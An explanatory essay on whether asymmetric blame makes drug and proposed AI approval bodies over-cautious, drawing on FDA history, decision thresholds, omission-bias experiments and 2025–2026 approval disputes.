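# Asymmetric blame and over-caution in independent safety approval bodies

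## What does a safety approval body decide, and how can it be wrong?

Many governments forbid companies to sell a medicine or start up a nuclear reactor without permission from a public agency, known as an approval body. Its officials work from incomplete evidence, so they sometimes approve a product that does more harm than good, and sometimes block or delay one that would have done more good than harm. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, argue that politicians and the press punish officials for the harmful products they approved and hardly notice the useful ones they blocked. Blame is asymmetric when officials receive more of it for one kind of error than for an equally harmful error of the other kind. The critics expect asymmetric blame to produce over-caution, meaning that officials refuse or delay approval more readily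 than the harm to the public from each kind of error justifies.

The argument is now also relevant to artificial intelligence. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists several proposals to license the most advanced AI systems on the FDA's model, including one that the emeritus professor Gary Marcus presented at a congressional hearing.

### Approval bodies, threshold bodies and independence

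Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto. The regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling the product.

A threshold body has a narrower job. It decides only whether a given system has reached a danger level that was set in advance, together with the restrictions that apply from that level on. For example, an AI developer might promise to lock down any model that could give a novice serious help in making a dangerous virus, and have an outside panel decide whether its newest model can.

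The FDA and a threshold panel differ in what happens while they are undecided. A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so indecision amounts to a temporary refusal. Under a threshold scheme, the developer usually continues until the panel declares that the threshold has been reached, and the model passes if the panel cannot decide. If the developer had to wait for the panel's clearance, the panel would in effect be an approval body.

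European law defines "independent" fairly exactly. *Directive (EU) 2019/944* (2019), on electricity markets, requires member states to keep their energy regulators separate from both industry and government. The heads of a regulator serve fixed terms of five to seven years, renewable once, and lose the post early only if they commit misconduct or no longer meet the conditions of office. The regulator controls its own budget, and its staff may not take direct instructions from a minister or a company when carrying out regulatory tasks.

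By that standard the FDA is not independent. It is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, and the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* gives the power to approve drugs to the department's secretary, for whom FDA officials act. In *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, Gardner (2026) reported that the secretary had just named another temporary head, after one commissioner resigned and the White House withdrew a nominee.

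Formal protection has also shrunk elsewhere in the US government. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president may dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). According to the law firm DLA Piper, the ruling lets the president remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will (*Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence*, 2026). The court treated the Federal Reserve separately and left one of its governors in office while her case continues. A new federal AI regulator would probably get no more protection than the FTC has. Its staff could still be independent of the companies they judge, even without independence from the president.

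### How a drug gets approved in the United States

A company begins with laboratory and animal tests, which answer basic questions about safety, as the FDA's *The Drug Development Process* puts it. Before giving the drug to people, the company sends the FDA its animal data, manufacturing information and trial plans. Reviewers have 30 days to look at them. They can order a "clinical hold", which delays or stops the trial, if volunteers would run an unreasonable risk or the investigators lack qualifications. Holds are rare, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, a page for patients that also gives the typical size and length of the trials that follow:

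| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Gather more safety data and refine the design of Phase 3 | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug helps, and catch rarer side effects | About 25–30% |

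Multiplying the shares in the last column shows that 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials make it through. Most drop out before the FDA receives an application, so the share of applications it approves is a poor measure of how strict the whole system is.

A company with good results files a new drug application, which must include every study it has run. The FDA's *Step 4* describes what happens next. Reviewers can refuse to file an incomplete application. Otherwise they have 6 to 10 months to review it. A medical officer and a statistician examine the clinical data, a pharmacologist examines the animal studies, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld results. Officials sometimes ask a committee of outside experts for advice. The review team then makes a recommendation and a senior official decides. Often the FDA neither approves nor rejects the drug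 outright, and may instead ask for a new analysis of existing data or for further studies. The company then chooses whether to continue, and it can also appeal.

The statute requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works. This means adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect claimed for it. Such evidence alone is not enough for approval, according to the FDA's draft guidance for companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Officials must also find the drug safe. Because all drugs have adverse effects, "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks.

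A pivotal trial is a large trial on which approval mainly rests. The FDA traditionally wanted two. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary, then two of the agency's leaders, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026) that one would normally be enough if other evidence confirmed it. The draft guidance issued in June sets out the same policy without changing the statute, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

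### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug without FDA approval if the agency did not object within 60 days of filing, according to Clarke in *50 Years*, an FDA account of the period. *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), from the Washington broadcaster WETA, recounts that the agency had seven full-time and four part-time reviewers for all new drug applications, and that a drug could go on sale without any review if they missed a deadline.

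In 1960 one of the newest reviewers, the pharmacologist Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in other countries prescribed for morning sickness. At the end of the 60 days she asked the manufacturer, Merrell, for better evidence. She did not necessarily think the drug was unsafe, but Merrell had not shown that it was safe. She held to this under constant pressure from the company, and about a year later researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, eventually found in thousands of babies, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. Thalidomide was never marketed in the United States, but drug makers of the time routinely sent new medicines to doctors to try on patients, and an FDA history counts 17 births of deformed infants there tied to the drug.

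Senator Estes Kefauver had been calling for stronger drug laws for two years, but few in Congress had listened. After the news about thalidomide, both houses passed his revised bill unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it in October 1962. The law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. It gave the FDA 180 days to evaluate an application, and no new drug could go on sale without the agency's express approval.

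The 1962 law only partly addressed what had gone wrong. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has noted that a rule about effectiveness would not have prevented the tragedy, because the problem with thalidomide was that it was dangerous. Kelsey had kept the drug off the American market under the old law, but she had to object in time to do so. Ending automatic approval removed the risk that an overworked reviewer would let a drug through by missing a deadline. It also meant that a drug stayed off the market if the agency did nothing, so inaction could now block a good drug but no longer let through a dangerous one.

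### The two errors

An approval body can decide in two ways about a product that is, on balance, either harmful or beneficial, which gives four outcomes:

| | The product's harms exceed its benefits | The product's benefits exceed its harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The body approves** | Wrongful approval | Correct approval |
| **The body refuses or delays** | Correct refusal | Wrongful refusal |

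A threshold body can make two corresponding mistakes. A false trigger occurs when it declares that the system has reached a danger level that the system has not reached, and a missed trigger occurs when it fails to declare that the system has reached one.

Writers on drug regulation usually call wrongful approval a Type I error and wrongful refusal a Type II error, as the Cato Institute's article does. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) uses the labels in a similar way, but defines a Type I error as the approval of an ineffective therapy, which need not be harmful.

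Some authors swap the labels "Type I" and "Type II", so readers have to check each time. In statistics, a Type I error means rejecting a starting assumption that is true, so which mistake gets the label depends on the assumption. If the assumption is "this drug does not work", a Type I error is approving a useless drug, but if it is "this product is safe", a Type I error is banning a safe one. The labels are easily swapped for AI thresholds because the natural starting assumption there is that the model has not reached the danger level. A Type I error is then a false trigger, which is the over-cautious mistake, whereas in the drug debate the over-cautious mistake is Type II.

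Wrongful refusal also covers several different losses. The most obvious is the outright refusal of a good drug, which leaves a file that outsiders can argue about. Another is delay while officials review an application, which now normally takes under a year. Required testing usually causes a much longer delay. Prasad and Makary write that bringing a new drug to market easily takes more than seven years on average, and they cite estimates of 30 to 150 million dollars for a single pivotal trial. Carpenter and Ezell locate the main burden of approval regulation in the experiments that come before the decision. Finally, some products are never developed because of the cost of the trials. These leave no application, so any figure for them is an estimate.

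It matters which of these losses a critic means, because an agency could review every application within weeks, approve nearly all of them, and still be over-cautious in the trials it demands. The FDA is responsible only for the trial time that its requirements add, since companies would do some testing without any regulator, if only to find out whether their products work.

### The public's decision threshold

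How cautious should an approval body be? Suppose officials put the probability that a product will do net harm at *p*. If it does, the public loses an amount *H*. If it does not, the public gains an amount *B*, in the same units, say years of healthy life. Refusal changes nothing and counts as zero. Approval is then worth, on average,

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H*

and officials who want the best result for the public should approve whenever this is above zero. Rearranging gives the rule: approve when

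*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

The right-hand side is the public's decision threshold, the probability of harm above which a body should refuse. For a product that would do the public 100 units of harm if it turned out harmful and 25 units of good if it turned out well, the threshold is 25 / (100 + 25), or 20%. At a 10% risk of harm, approval has an expected good of 22.5 and an expected harm of 10, a net gain of 12.5. At a 30% risk, the expected good is 17.5 and the expected harm is 30, a net loss of 12.5.

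Officials can usually also ask for another trial, and they can be right to do so even for a product they would approve if they had to decide today. Suppose the trial would show for certain whether the product is harmful. By the same arithmetic, immediate approval at a 10% risk is worth 12.5. Waiting for the trial and approving the product only if it is not harmful is worth 22.5, minus the benefit patients miss while waiting. Waiting is better unless the delay removes more than about 44% of the benefit. Real trials are less conclusive, so the tolerable delay is shorter.

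All of this assumes that somebody can estimate *p*. For drugs this is often realistic, because regulators usually know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have well-tested statistical models for them, as Carpenter and Ezell observe. They doubt that the same holds for the most advanced AI systems, where the possible harms are unclear. The formula still describes what an AI body would be trying to weigh, but two competent panels could put very different numbers into it.

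Under this rule, a body can be strict without being over-cautious. Suppose it turns down 100 products like the earlier one with a threshold of 20%, each with a 25% risk of harm. It is right to refuse them, even though about 75 would have been beneficial, because approving all 100 would have brought benefits of about 75 × 25 = 1,875 and harms of about 25 × 100 = 2,500. A critic who learned the products' true effects would still count about 75 wrongful refusals, and might call the record scandalous.

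If the stakes are reversed, with *H* at 25 and *B* at 100, as might be true of a drug for a fatal disease with no other treatment, the threshold rises to 80%. A body that approved such drugs only up to a 50% risk of harm would be over-cautious, even though most people would think it reckless. Montazerhodjat and Lo similarly argue that calling drug regulators too conservative or too aggressive without stating the costs and benefits for patients is "uninformed and vacuous". Showing that a body is over-cautious requires estimates of *B* and *H*, and evidence that the body refuses approval at risks below the threshold they imply. Asymmetric blame is one possible reason for such refusals, because officials who suffer personally for the harms they allow, but not for the benefits they block, have reason to act as if *H* were larger than it is.

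## Are regulators blamed more for harms they allow than for benefits they block?

In a speech in October 1974, the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that congressional committees had held more hearings to criticise drug approvals than he could count, but that he could find no case in the agency's history of a committee investigating a failure to approve a drug. He thought his staff had learned that they would probably face an investigation if they approved a controversial drug, but not if they refused it. Critics of the FDA have quoted the speech ever since.

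Schmidt was himself under attack in 1974, when he described pressure to refuse drugs. FDA's *Alexander Schmidt*, a short official biography, mentions frequent congressional hearings during his term, and a U.S. Senate (1974) record lists him as a witness on August 16. In an FDA oral history, a former official recalls that the sharpest criticism came at a hearing that summer, when John Nestor and several other FDA reviewers complained of the opposite pressure, to approve drugs they considered unproven or even unsafe.

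### The argument step by step

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page on FDAReview.org, illustrates this incentive with an imaginary child. If a new drug makes him gravely ill, television reporters film him in hospital and later interview his grieving parents, and viewers blame the drug company, the officials who approved the drug and perhaps the doctor. If instead he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctors will probably never learn that the drug could have helped. If they do find out and ask, the FDA can reply that it must withhold the drug until it has resolved safety questions, and nobody can contradict it.

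For blame to make regulators over-cautious, people must be able to identify the victims of a harmful approval much more easily than the victims of a refusal, and the press and legislators must respond mainly to victims they can identify. Officials must then change their decisions to avoid criticism, as they do in the economist Clare Leaver's model of regulators who try to minimize complaints.

The best-known story from inside the agency comes from Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994. In the early 1980s, his team reviewed human insulin made with genetically engineered bacteria and was ready to recommend approval after four months. The average review then took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, telling him to "think how bad it will look" if something went wrong after such a quick approval.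 The FDA still approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after receiving the application. The story is good evidence that one official feared blame, but that fear delayed the approval very little.

Miller's other example is the swine flu vaccine that the FDA approved in 1976. The vaccine prevented influenza, but a small number of recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a temporary paralysis. According to Miller, officials are punished for mistakes like this one in hearings, television programmes and editorials, and an honest error over a prominent product can ruin a career. He adds that civil servants have secure jobs so that they can ignore such pressure, but that in his experience this did not work. If he is right, fixed terms and protection from dismissal would not be enough to make an independent body indifferent to blame.

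In *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay for the Foundation for Economic Education, the economist Alex Tabarrok wrote that people who die because the FDA failed to approve a good drug are buried in an "invisible graveyard". He also argued that mistaken refusals last longer than mistaken approvals. Doctors and researchers keep observing a drug after it is approved, so they tend to find out if it is harmful. Testing usually stops when a drug is not approved, so almost nobody learns whether it would have worked.

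### Acts and omissions in the laboratory

In psychology, omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. For an approval body, approving a product is the act and leaving it off the market is the omission, so the bias would work against approval.

In *Reluctance to vaccinate* (1990), Ritov and Baron asked participants to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Anyone who only wanted the child to survive should have accepted any rate below 10 per 10,000. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, report that most participants stopped well below 9. Among these reluctant participants, the average limit was about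 5, and some would accept no risk at all. The average reluctant participant therefore counted one death from the vaccine about as heavily as two deaths from the flu.

The reluctance shrank sharply when the researchers told participants that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. The patients whom a drug harms are mostly different people from those it saves, so drug approval usually resembles the condition in which the bias was strong.

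These answers concern what people would do, whereas the argument about regulators concerns whom people blame. An experiment that Spranca, Minsk and Baron published in 1991 comes closer to measuring blame. A tennis player, John, knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. In one version, John recommends the dressing. In another, he is about to recommend it when the opponent chooses it unprompted, and John says nothing. Of 33 participants, 10 judged John's behaviour worse when he recommended the dressing, none judged it worse when he kept quiet, and 23 saw no difference. Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated the experiment in *Action-Inaction Asymmetries in Moral Scenarios* (2020) with 313 people, who held John more responsible when he acted, by roughly half a standard deviation, a moderate difference.

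The vaccination results are more contested. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (2003), Connolly and Reb argued that earlier studies had not shown that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate, or that such reluctance would be a bias. Among the 103 undergraduates and 192 other adults they studied, a clear majority of each group chose to vaccinate when the vaccine and the disease were equally risky. But Asch, Baron and colleagues found evidence of the bias in real decisions. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, they mailed questionnaires to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had printed articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine, and found more omission bias among mothers who resisted vaccination. These subscribers are hardly typical parents. Overall, the evidence supports a bias of uncertain size in many people, and is firmer for judgements of responsibility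 than for vaccination.

Two further results from Baron and Ritov complicate the application to regulators. They asked 62 students to compare two investors who ended the year with the same result, one after switching shares and the other after keeping his. When the alternative would have paid more, 42 of the 62 thought the investor who had kept his shares would feel better. When the alternative would have paid less, students tended to think the investor who had switched would feel better, by 36 to 24 in one version, but this difference was not statistically significant. If actions attract extra credit as well as extra blame, an official who approves a successful drug should gain something too. The critics' argument works only if that credit goes elsewhere, which is plausible because patients thank their doctors and the company that made the drug.

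The pair also describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which keeping things as they were required action, and participants preferred to let the change happen. So omission bias favours whatever will happen if the decision-maker does nothing. It would make an official reluctant both to approve a new drug and to halt an activity already under way.

### Do named victims matter more?

The other psychological claim is that people care more about one identified victim than about many anonymous ones. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported the standard experiment in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007). They paid participants $5 for an unrelated task, then invited them to give some of it to a charity for children in Africa. Participants who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. A third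 group read both and gave $1.43, so the statistics may have weakened the appeal of Rokia's story.

Later work found a much smaller identifiable victim effect. In *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (2016), Lee and Feeley combined 41 results and found a very small average correlation of 0.05. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023), Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated parts of the original study with about 1,000 people and found no effect. Their use of hypothetical donations may have dulled people's responses, but they also found signs that journals had tended to publish only the positive results.

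The argument made by critics of the FDA would be only slightly weaker without this effect, because it depends mostly on whether victims know what happened to them. The donation experiments did not test that. The donors all knew that somebody needed help, and the researchers varied only how vividly they described that person. The parents in the example from FDAReview.org do not know that they have lost anything, so they cannot complain to a newspaper or a member of Congress, however sympathetic the public would be if they did.

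### From psychology to the FDA

Political scientists have reached similar conclusions about governments. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size, so politicians try harder to escape blame for unpopular decisions than to win credit for popular ones. Christopher Hood argued in *The Blame Game* (2011) that blame requires people to see a harm as avoidable and to hold somebody responsible for it. Officials can protect themselves from being held responsible by following fixed procedures, sharing a decision among many people, or not providing a risky service at all.

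These habits are easy to find in drug regulation. An official who asks for another trial is following a procedure, and one who consults a panel of outside experts is sharing responsibility. The Cato Institute article accuses the FDA of convening panels to provide "cover" for decisions it has already made. But neither Weaver nor Hood implies that blame must fall on approvals. A senator facing angry patients has the same reason to avoid blame, and will press the agency to approve.

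Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, applied the psychology to the FDA in detail. Suppose a drug raises a patient's chance of survival by an amount *i* because it treats the disease, and lowers it by *r* because of side effects. A patient who only wants to live should take the drug whenever *i* is greater than *r*. Someone who considers it worse to die from the drug than from the disease multiplies *r* by a weight *w* and takes the drug only when

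*i* > *w* × *r*.

With *w* at 1.5, a drug with a 10% chance of killing the patient must offer at least a 15% chance of saving him. Viscusi and Zeckhauser think *w* should be 1 but argue that the FDA behaves as if it were higher. In the flu experiment, the average reluctant participant had a *w* of about 2.

They add that people are especially wary of risks they cannot measure precisely. In a study by Viscusi, 91 state court judges imagined running a drug company that had to choose between two versions of a dye for medical scans. The old version had a well-established risk of killing 1 patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new version was lower, 1 in 150,000, but some scientists believed the risk was zero and others believed it could be as high as 1 in 50,000. The two versions were otherwise identical, yet 57% of the judges chose the old one, accepting more expected deaths in exchange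 for certainty about the risk.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser consider uncertainty about a product's risk a reason to favor it when the decision can be reversed. If the product turns out to be dangerous, the regulator can withdraw it, and if it turns out to be safer than expected, patients keep the benefit for years. But a withdrawal embarrasses whoever gave the approval, so a regulator who fears blame will prefer a product whose risks are better known. In a training course they gave to FDA officials in the early 1980s, Viscusi and Zeckhauser asked why officials would not act on their best estimate of an uncertain risk. The most common answer was that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide.

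That answer is direct evidence of motive, though it comes from the authors' memory of a classroom some thirty years earlier. The judges' responses are weaker evidence about the FDA, because they mostly explained their choice by the danger of lawsuits, from which FDA reviewers are immune, as *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* points out. Viscusi and Zeckhauser also concede that outsiders cannot readily observe how the FDA weighs benefits against risks, and they describe their picture of its policy as stylised. They make a good case that officials have a reason to be over-cautious, but they do not measure how over-cautious officials are.

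### When refusal brought the blame

Schmidt's observation about Congress soon went out of date. In 1980, government auditors sent a House subcommittee a report titled *FDA Drug Approval--A Lengthy Process That Delays The Availability Of Important New Drugs*. It put the average approval time at 20 months, of which the FDA accounted for 17. *Hill Hearing Casts Spotlight On FDA Drug Approval Process*, in the trade publication Pink Sheet, describes a later hearing at which senior FDA official Janet Woodcock had to defend the agency against criticism that it was too slow. Even a U.S. Senate hearing of 2005–06, which its chairman called because of controversies over drug safety, opened with a warning that overreacting could be as dangerous as doing nothing.

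The best-known attack on the FDA for withholding drugs came from people with AIDS. On October 11, 1988, activists held a protest called "Seize Control of the FDA" at the agency's headquarters. Two weeks later, Viscusi and Zeckhauser write, the agency announced a faster approval process for HIV drugs. The protest may not have caused the change, since officials do not usually write such a policy in two weeks. The campaign led the Reagan administration to set up a committee on approvals of cancer and AIDS drugs. Patients told the committee that they were willing to accept more risk because they had no other treatment.

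*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, which supports the blame argument, treats AIDS as a rare exception in which the patients were well organised and vocal. It adds that criticism was mild even then, because officials could say they were only doing their job. Later disputes suggest that such exceptions are less rare than the paper claims.

In 2016 the FDA was considering eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. The main study had only 12 participants, and the company compared them with past patients rather than a placebo group. In April a panel of outside experts answered no, by 7 votes to 3 with three abstentions, to one of the FDA's questions about the evidence, while families of boys with the disease pleaded for approval. The Cato Institute article, written before the drug was approved, presents this as an example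 of an agency blocking a good drug to protect itself. But that September Woodcock overruled the reviewers who thought the company had not shown a benefit, and the FDA granted eteplirsen "accelerated" approval, which is provisional, relies on early signs of benefit and requires the company to run further trials.

The Alzheimer's Association campaigned for approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug from Biogen, but the FDA was blamed for approving it. In November 2020 the agency asked 11 outside experts whether the one favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and none said yes. It gave the drug accelerated approval in June 2021 anyway. Three of the experts resigned in protest, Medicare restricted payment for the drug, and two House committees investigated. Their December 2022 report criticised the drug's price and the FDA's unusually close cooperation with Biogen.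 As Schmidt would have predicted, officials got into trouble for approving a drug. The trouble did not start with a grieving family on television, though, and the critics were mainly scientists and legislators who objected to weak evidence, high cost and irregular procedure.

### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

Disputes in these two years were a harder test of the argument, because the FDA's leaders restricted or refused several products and then faced the consequences in public.

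| Product | Intended use | What the FDA did | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elevidys (Sarepta) | Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Asked for a halt to shipments in July 2025 | Shipments for patients who could walk resumed within days |
| mRNA flu vaccine (Moderna) | Influenza | Refused to start a review in February 2026 | The FDA agreed to a review about a week later |
| RP1, later Tudriqev (Replimune) | Advanced melanoma | Refused approval in July 2025 and April 2026 | Accelerated approval in August 2026 |
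| AMT-130 (uniQure) | Huntington's disease | Withdrew its support for the company's evidence in late 2025 | Application under review, decision due by May 1, 2027 |
| Deramiocel (Capricor) | Heart disease in Duchenne patients | Refused approval in July 2025 and November 2026 | The company is contesting the refusal |

The Sarepta dispute is the hardest to reconcile with the original argument. In 2025 two teenagers with Duchenne died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, a Sarepta gene therapy already on the market, and a man died in a trial of another of the company's gene therapies. Reporters covered these identifiable deaths widely, so by that argument officials should have been safe from blame for restricting Elevidys. Instead, families and conservative commentators attacked them for taking it away. Ten days after asking Sarepta to stop shipments, the FDA let them resume for patients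 who could still walk. The next day Vinay Prasad, who ran the division responsible for vaccines and gene therapies, left the agency, though he returned within two weeks. He left partly because of the dispute and partly because the activist Laura Loomer had been circulating old remarks in which he criticised President Trump. In November 2025, after the dispute had died down, the FDA added its most serious type of warning to Elevidys and limited it to patients who can walk.

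Moderna got an FDA decision reversed without the help of a patient movement. The agency had refused to review the company's flu vaccine because Moderna had compared it with a standard vaccine instead of the stronger kind recommended for older people. Moderna made the refusal public, and the FDA agreed to review the vaccine after the company revised its application.

Replimune had to wait longer for approval of RP1, an engineered virus that doctors inject into melanoma tumours and give together with an existing drug, Opdivo. The company tested the combination on 140 patients whose cancer had grown despite earlier treatment, with no comparison group. *How RP1 Plus Nivolumab Overcame Two CRLs to Win Approval in Melanoma* (Doherty, 2026) recounts the dispute over the results. Replimune reported that tumours shrank substantially in 33.6% of patients, and argued that only 5 to 7% would have responded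 to more of the same class of drug as Opdivo. FDA staff objected that shrinkage in an injected tumour was a poor measure of the effect on the disease. When they left out patients whose measured tumours had all been injected, along with some others, the figure fell to 15.7%.

After the April 2026 refusal, some oncologists and the editorial board of the *Wall Street Journal* protested, according to PharmaVoice. Replimune laid off staff in two rounds and said the system had failed, not the medicine. It also complained that the FDA had gone back on its advice. For the second review, the FDA had brought in a new team that never met the company, which the agency said was a precaution against bias. FDA commissioner Marty Makary maintained that the decision rested strictly on science.

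Prasad left for good that April and Makary stepped down in May. Replimune's share price rose 7% on Makary's exit and uniQure's rose 5%, so investors apparently believed the refusals had depended partly on who was in charge. In June the FDA accepted a third application for RP1. On July 30 its outside advisers voted 10 to 3 that the trial results were meaningful, and the agency approved the drug a week later. Gardner (2026), in *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*, credits physicians, patients and the advisers with persuading the FDA to reconsider. A larger trial with a comparison group should produce results in late 2027. Until then, nobody will know whether the two refusals kept a good drug from patients or the critics pushed the agency into approving a poor one.

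UniQure's experience was similar. AMT-130 is its gene therapy for Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, and the company judged the therapy's effect by comparing treated patients with untreated ones from outside the trial. In late 2025 uniQure announced that the FDA no longer considered this comparison adequate. *AMT-130 at Four Years*, which HDBuzz wrote for families with the disease, says the community then engaged with the agency until the agency re-examined the question. *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA* (Bell, 2026) reported that the FDA reversed itself again after Makary and Prasad had left. The application is now under priority review, according to uniQure (2026).

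The evidence is still thin. In September 2026, uniQure (2026) published results for the 12 patients followed for four years after a high dose. On the trial's main measure, their disease had progressed 44% more slowly than in the comparison group, but the *p*-value was 0.144, meaning that if the therapy did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 14% of the time. Other measures and the three-year results looked better. An official who doubted this evidence in 2025 was not obviously over-cautious.

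Makary's exit followed disputes over vaping products and the abortion pill mifepristone as well as his refusals of drugs, so the refusals alone don't explain it. Opponents of abortion had attacked the FDA for approving a new generic version of the pill in 2025, which is blame for allowing a product rather than blocking one. The agency was also in turmoil, and its main drug centre had five directors in 2025, by PharmaVoice's count. Makary and Prasad had not been cautious across the board either, since they had made one pivotal trial the new default. Still, the episode shows that a commissioner could refuse a few prominent products and become a target for it, which Schmidt had thought practically impossible.

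Capricor is the exception among the five, because loud complaints have not so far won approval for its cell therapy. The therapy is for the same disease as Elevidys, so it had the same organised families behind it. But *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel* (Fidler, 2026) reports that outside experts concluded in July that the company had not proved a benefit. The FDA refused the therapy again in November, months after Makary had left, and took the unusual step of publicly accusing the company of "serious data integrity violations" (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*). *A Letter That Never Arrived* (Corbit, 2026) reports that Capricor disputes the agency's account and that its chief executive has promised to pursue every available path.

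### Who is able to complain

In nearly all of these disputes, the people who stood to lose from a refusal knew what they were losing. The product had a name and had been through trials, and some patients had taken it and believed it helped. In most of the disputes, a company with a great deal of money at stake was also talking to reporters. AIDS, Duchenne and Huntington's patients belonged to communities that could organise quickly. FDAReview.org describes a very different case, in which a child dies without anyone hearing of the drug that would have saved him. Tabarrok's claim that a refused drug disappears from view does not fit cases where a company can apply three times.

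Some evidence beyond famous cases fits the same pattern. In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), Daniel Carpenter studied 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. The agency approved drugs faster when the disease received more press coverage and when the richest organisation representing its patients had more money. One would expect this if officials also fear blame for delay and that blame depends on who is able to complain.

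Expert opinion also seems to affect how much blame regulators receive. Oncologists and the FDA's own advisers backed Replimune, while the advisers on Capricor's therapy sided with the agency. An official who refuses a drug is much better protected when patients protest if the advisory panel supported the refusal. Two cases are not enough to be confident about this, and aducanumab shows that an agency can also be blamed for approving a drug against its advisers' advice.

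Harm from an approved product can be as hard to see as harm from a refusal. Thalidomide caused rare and unmistakable birth defects, but the painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common anyway, so nobody could say which patients it had killed. Officials who approve such a drug may escape blame for years.

The cases therefore support a narrower claim than Schmidt's. Officials get blamed for losses that people can see and have the means to protest, whether the loss comes from an approval or a refusal. When a well-known drug for a fatal disease reaches the end of its trials, refusing it can bring as much blame as approving it, or more, which may even push officials to approve too readily. Schmidt's claim is much stronger for losses that occur earlier in development. If a testing requirement adds two years to every drug's development, patients who die in those two years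 rarely know which drug would have saved them. If the cost of trials stops a company from developing a drug at all, patients have no product to demand and no company is seeking its approval.

Nobody knows yet how often officials face each kind of blame. A fair comparison would need a list of wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals that did about the same amount of harm, and the criticism each attracted, but nobody has compiled one. Disputes that reach the newspapers are a biased sample because they are the ones somebody complained about. They show that refusing doesn't always protect officials from blame, but they would not include the quiet refusal of a small company's useful drug when no patient group had campaigned for it.

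## When does uneven blame change an official's decision?

Officials will make many decisions the same way whether or not they fear blame. They will approve a product that is almost certainly safe and useful, and refuse one that is probably harmful. Fear of blame changes their decisions on the products in between, which can be identified by adapting the formula for the public's decision threshold.

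### Adding blame to the threshold

The public's rule is to approve a product when its probability of net harm, *p*, is below *B* / (*B* + *H*). Suppose that officials fear blame and therefore count each unit of harm from an approval *w* times, and each unit of benefit lost through a refusal *v* times. They will approve when

*p* < *vB* / (*vB* + *wH*).

With *H* at 100 and *B* at 25, the public's threshold is 20%. The table shows what different amounts of blame do to it.

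| Weight on harm from approval (*w*) | Weight on benefit lost by refusal (*v*) | Officials' threshold | Resulting mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 20% | None |
| 4 | 1 | About 6% | Wrong refusals at risks of 6% to 20% |
| 4 | 2 | About 11% | Wrong refusals at risks of 11% to 20% |
| 4 | 4 | 20% | None |
| 4 | 8 | About 33% | Wrong approvals at risks of 20% to 33% |

In the second row, officials count harms from approval four times over and feel no extra blame for refusals. Wrongly refusing a product with a 7% risk loses the public 16.25 units on average, whereas refusing one with a 19% risk loses only 1.25. The total damage therefore depends on how many products fall in the range of risks where officials wrongly refuse, and on how close those products are to the bottom of it. An agency that receives mostly clear cases could make few wrong decisions even if most of its officials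 fear blame.

The weight of four is only illustrative. The average reluctant participant in the flu vaccine experiment had a weight of about two, which would put the threshold at 11%, but those participants were deciding about their own child, not a stranger's medicine.

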